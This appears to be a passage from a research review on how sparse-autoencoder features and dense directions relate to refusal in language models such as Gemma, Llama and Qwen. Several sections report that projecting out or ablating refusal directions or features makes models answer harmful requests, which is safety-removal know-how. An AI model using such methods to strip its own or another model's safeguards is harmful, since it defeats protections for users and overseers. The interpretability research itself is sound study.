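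Kazei used a public SAE to find which features make up the direction associated with declining to answer. These included features for hedging, politeness, official-sounding language and apology, and one that promotes the word "as" in English and Chinese. The "as" feature was active on every refusal, at an average of 268, and on 49% of wrong answers. Adding 200 units of its decoder direction changed the first word in none of 30 replies, while adding 750 changed it in all 30, and the effect had levelled off at about 500. The necessary strength is therefore between 200 and 500, a range that includes the feature's average activation on refusals. The experiment doesn't show whether that activation would be enough without other features contributing, but copying the feature's value from real refusals would test this.

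Kazei concludes that this one feature produces the opening word and has the causal effect, while the others are only associated with refusals. The evidence for the opening word is strong but not very surprising, since a feature that promotes "as" will produce "as" if researchers add enough of it just before the output. The evidence against the other features is weaker. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, yet strengthening it never made a reply begin with "Sorry". This shows the risk of inferring a feature's effect from when it is active, but the feature may still help a refusal continue after its first word.

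Kazei says the result locates where the model writes its choice of opening, not the earlier computation behind that choice. The result concerns refusals due to missing knowledge, and Kazei didn't test whether refusals of harmful requests use the same direction.

### Enough, needed and normally used

Inducing refusal shows that a patch is enough to produce it. Suppressing refusal shows that the model needed whatever the patch removed. Neither result shows that the model normally uses the feature to refuse, as four hypothetical features illustrate:

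- A is active on harmful prompts and triggers refusal.
- B is a backup that becomes active, and triggers refusal, only when A is missing.
- C normally appears in customer-service emails and promotes the words "I'm sorry".
- D helps the model write coherent sentences.

| Feature | Active on harmful prompts | Strengthening it causes refusal | Removing it alone stops refusal | Role in ordinary refusals |
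|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No, because B takes over | Triggers them |
| B | No | Yes | No | None |
| C | No | Yes | No | None |
| D | Yes | No | Yes, by ruining the reply | The same as in any other reply |

Strengthening and removing give identical results for concepts A, B and C, although only A triggers ordinary refusals. Removal makes D look like the best candidate for the cause of refusal unless the researchers check that the replies still make sense.

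Copying natural activation values distinguishes A from B and C. If researchers copy A's activation from a harmful prompt into a harmless one, the model refuses. Copying B or C changes nothing, because both are zero on the harmful prompt. Copying A's activation from the harmless prompt into the harmful one would not reveal A's role, because B would cause the refusal instead. Researchers therefore need to copy in both directions.

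The silent features that Prakash and colleagues found resemble B, so they may help a damaged model keep refusing without playing a part in how an undamaged model refuses. O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature of Phi-3 Mini, which shows only that the feature is enough to cause refusal. Yeo and colleagues multiply features by negative factors, which not only removes the features' effect but also pushes the model in the opposite direction, so their results don't show that the model needed those features to refuse.

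LOCA comes closer to ordinary use because it copies natural values, though only in one direction. Some of the concepts it finds, such as full stops in text about chemical companies, are hard to connect with refusal.

Anyone who wants to predict which prompts the model will refuse, or to monitor the patched feature as a warning sign, needs to know whether the model normally uses that feature. Monitoring B or C, for example, would reveal nothing on ordinary harmful prompts. A developer who only wants to control refusal may not need this information.

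### Whether the feature stands for the concept

The best evidence for a feature's label is a specific effect that the label predicts. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, strengthening an "infectious disease" feature made the model refuse a question about a laboratory experiment. A general push towards refusal wouldn't explain the match between the feature's subject and the request the model refused.

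Features picked for their link to refusal often have less obvious meanings, which depend on the text used to train the SAE. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two SAEs from the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on chat data and the other on web text. In the chat-trained SAE, the feature that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts was active on template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-trained SAE, the corresponding feature was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next one on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. One feature from the chat-trained SAE approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 from the web-trained one.

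The researchers think harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE trained on it to learn a feature for them, while text that merely mentions harm is common. A web-trained SAE may therefore have a feature for "mentions something harmful", while a chat-trained one may have a feature for "a harmful request has just ended". Patching either feature could suppress refusal, but each result would suggest a different cause.

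Even the better feature could represent either the harmfulness of the request or the model's coming refusal, because the end of a harmful request is also the point just before a refusal. To distinguish these, researchers could measure the feature's activation on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, as Zhao and colleagues did with whole activations.

Instruction tuning creates another problem for labels based on the base model. Lieberum and colleagues tentatively suggested that tuning mostly changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones, and Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue the same in *Feature Drift*. Using one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features most associated with harmful requests in the base model and the 64 most associated with them in the instruction-tuned model. Only five features were on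 both lists.

This helps explain why base-model SAEs work on chat models. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that they do in several model families, up to Mistral 7B, judging by how well the model still predicts text. But it also means a feature can acquire a role in refusal that isn't reflected in its label. If the label is based on passages from the base model, it describes what the feature responded to before the model learned to refuse. This could account for some of the odd labels in experiments on Gemma and Llama, such as those about advertising and programming. A label based on the instruction-tuned model's conversations would be better evidence of the feature's role in refusal.

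### Whether features are units of the model

Many features appear in one SAE but not in another trained on the same activations, so it is doubtful that the model builds its computations from them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a 30% overlap between two SAEs for Llama 3 8B. Those SAEs had very large dictionaries and were trained on the output of an MLP, while most refusal experiments patch the residual stream. Smaller dictionaries and longer training gave more overlap. Among nine SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, so they aren't all noise.

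According to the same paper, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told the researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. So if two studies find similar refusal features in Gemma with these SAEs, that doesn't show that SAEs from another seed would contain them too.

The results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) are partly reassuring. The researchers trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or the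 model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

Refusal features may not be stable across SAE seeds. Refusals are rare in web text, and rare features were less stable in GPT-2. A feature can also strongly affect refusal while contributing almost nothing to average prediction. To test stability directly, researchers could train several SAEs with different seeds on the same chat model and check whether each contains a matching refusal feature with the same effect.

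Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same part of the activation space, even though the individual features differ. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE learns three features with these directions:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

A second SAE learns three others, also perpendicular and of length 1:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

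The highest cosine similarity between a feature in the first set and one in the second is 0.67. Both papers require at least 0.7 for a match, so by that standard the two SAEs would share no features. Yet either set of directions can express any vector in the space. Raising the first feature of the second SAE by 3 adds the vector (2, 2, −1). A researcher with the first SAE would describe the same patch as raising two features by 2 and lowering a third by 1.

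Adding a given vector has the same effect whichever SAE the researcher used, so seed dependence doesn't undermine the finding that the vector causes refusal. But it undermines the claim that one concept caused the refusal, since another SAE might divide the same vector among three concepts. Shared subspaces offer only limited reassurance. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features of GPT-2 span about 60% of the available dimensions, so the same patch could still be explained in very different ways.

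### Several directions with the same effect

A patch can also succeed along a direction that differs greatly from the one the model normally uses. Kazei cites 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that steered refusal of harmful requests along a set of directions that are far from parallel. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found different directions for different kinds of refusal, and steering along them had similar effects. In Kazei's own study, the "as" feature and the classifier's direction were about 81° apart, but a strong push along either produced the same opening words.

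Galichin and colleagues combined the 64 features most associated with harm in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B into the best possible approximation of the refusal direction. The approximation was poor, with a cosine similarity of only 0.51, but projecting it out reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as projecting out the refusal direction itself. Adding the approximation made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. When they chose the 64 features from the base model's activations instead, the similarity was 0.34, and projecting out that approximation left about 70% of replies safe.

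If r is the refusal direction and u is the approximation, both of length 1, projecting out u leaves this much of r along its original direction:

1 − (r·u)² = 1 − 0.51² ≈ 0.74

Removing about a quarter of the refusal direction was therefore enough to make the model comply, unless the rest of u also contributed. The model may refuse only when the refusal signal exceeds a threshold, so that a modest reduction stops the refusal. Alternatively, the 64 features may carry causes of refusal that the difference of means doesn't capture. The patch's success is compatible with both explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by splitting u into parts parallel and perpendicular to r and projecting out each part alone.

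The same result shows why controlling refusal with a particular set of features is weak evidence that those features cause it. If a direction 59° away from the refusal direction works as well, other sets of features with other labels may work too.

### Features against a dense direction

If SAE features were the units the model uses, one might expect them to steer it at least as well as a single dense vector. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, seemed to show the opposite. Its authors concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. The benchmark asks a patched model to carry out an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept. A language model rates the reply from 0 to 2 for fluency (F), following the instruction (I) and including the concept (C), and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

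score = 3 / (1/F + 1/I + 1/C)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen's reply shows that much of the poor result came from how the features were chosen and labelled. With their original Neuronpedia labels, 100 random features scored about as badly as the SAE features in AxBench. Features selected with the help of Stack Exchange tags did better even with their original labels. With the tags as labels, they did nearly as well as fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

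AxBench provides little evidence about refusal. It tests whether a model can mention a concept such as baseball while still following an instruction. A patch that successfully induces refusal makes the model stop following the instruction, so it would score zero. The comparison with prompting also applies only to inducing refusal, because a developer can ask a model to be more cautious but can't simply ask it to answer harmful requests.

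Direct comparisons between SAE features and the refusal direction are mixed. Yeo and colleagues treat removing the refusal direction as the upper bound for their feature patches. But in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, which tested 100 harmful requests, projecting out the decoder direction of one feature from the chat-trained SAE suppressed refusal slightly better than projecting out the refusal direction. The two edits differed only in the direction removed, so this is a fair test of the directions. However, the score counted only refusals and doesn't measure how useful the answers were.

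The SAE's training method can also make a large difference. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* adjusts decoder directions so that they vary smoothly across neurons that tend to be active together. In Llama 3 8B, this raised a selective-refusal score by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, compared with the same steering method using an ordinary SAE. A weak result from one set of public SAEs is therefore poor evidence against features in general. Even if the dense direction clearly outperformed SAE features, it wouldn't be the better explanation, because it doesn't show which concepts it combines.

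### The models behind the evidence

Most experiments that patch SAE features to change refusal use models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, mainly from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Phi families. Arditi and colleagues found evidence for dense refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but SAE features may behave differently at that size. A larger model might separate harm from refusal more cleanly, or have more backups that take over when researchers remove a feature. Researchers can use Gemma Scope 2 to test some of this in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

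According to Kazei, Lindsey and colleagues studied the features involved when Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions it can't answer. Declining appears to be the default in that model, and features that activate on familiar names suppress it. An earlier study found the same in Gemma 2. Kazei found the reverse in Qwen 3 1.7B, which attempts an answer by default and declines mainly when a question mentions a date after the model's training data ends.

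Size doesn't explain such differences. Of the questions about events after that date that it failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5%, while Qwen 3 1.7B declined about a third. Kazei suspects that later training determines which response is the default, noting that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it tended to get wrong. If the same is true of harmful requests, a feature's role in refusal could differ between models of the same size, or between versions of one model.
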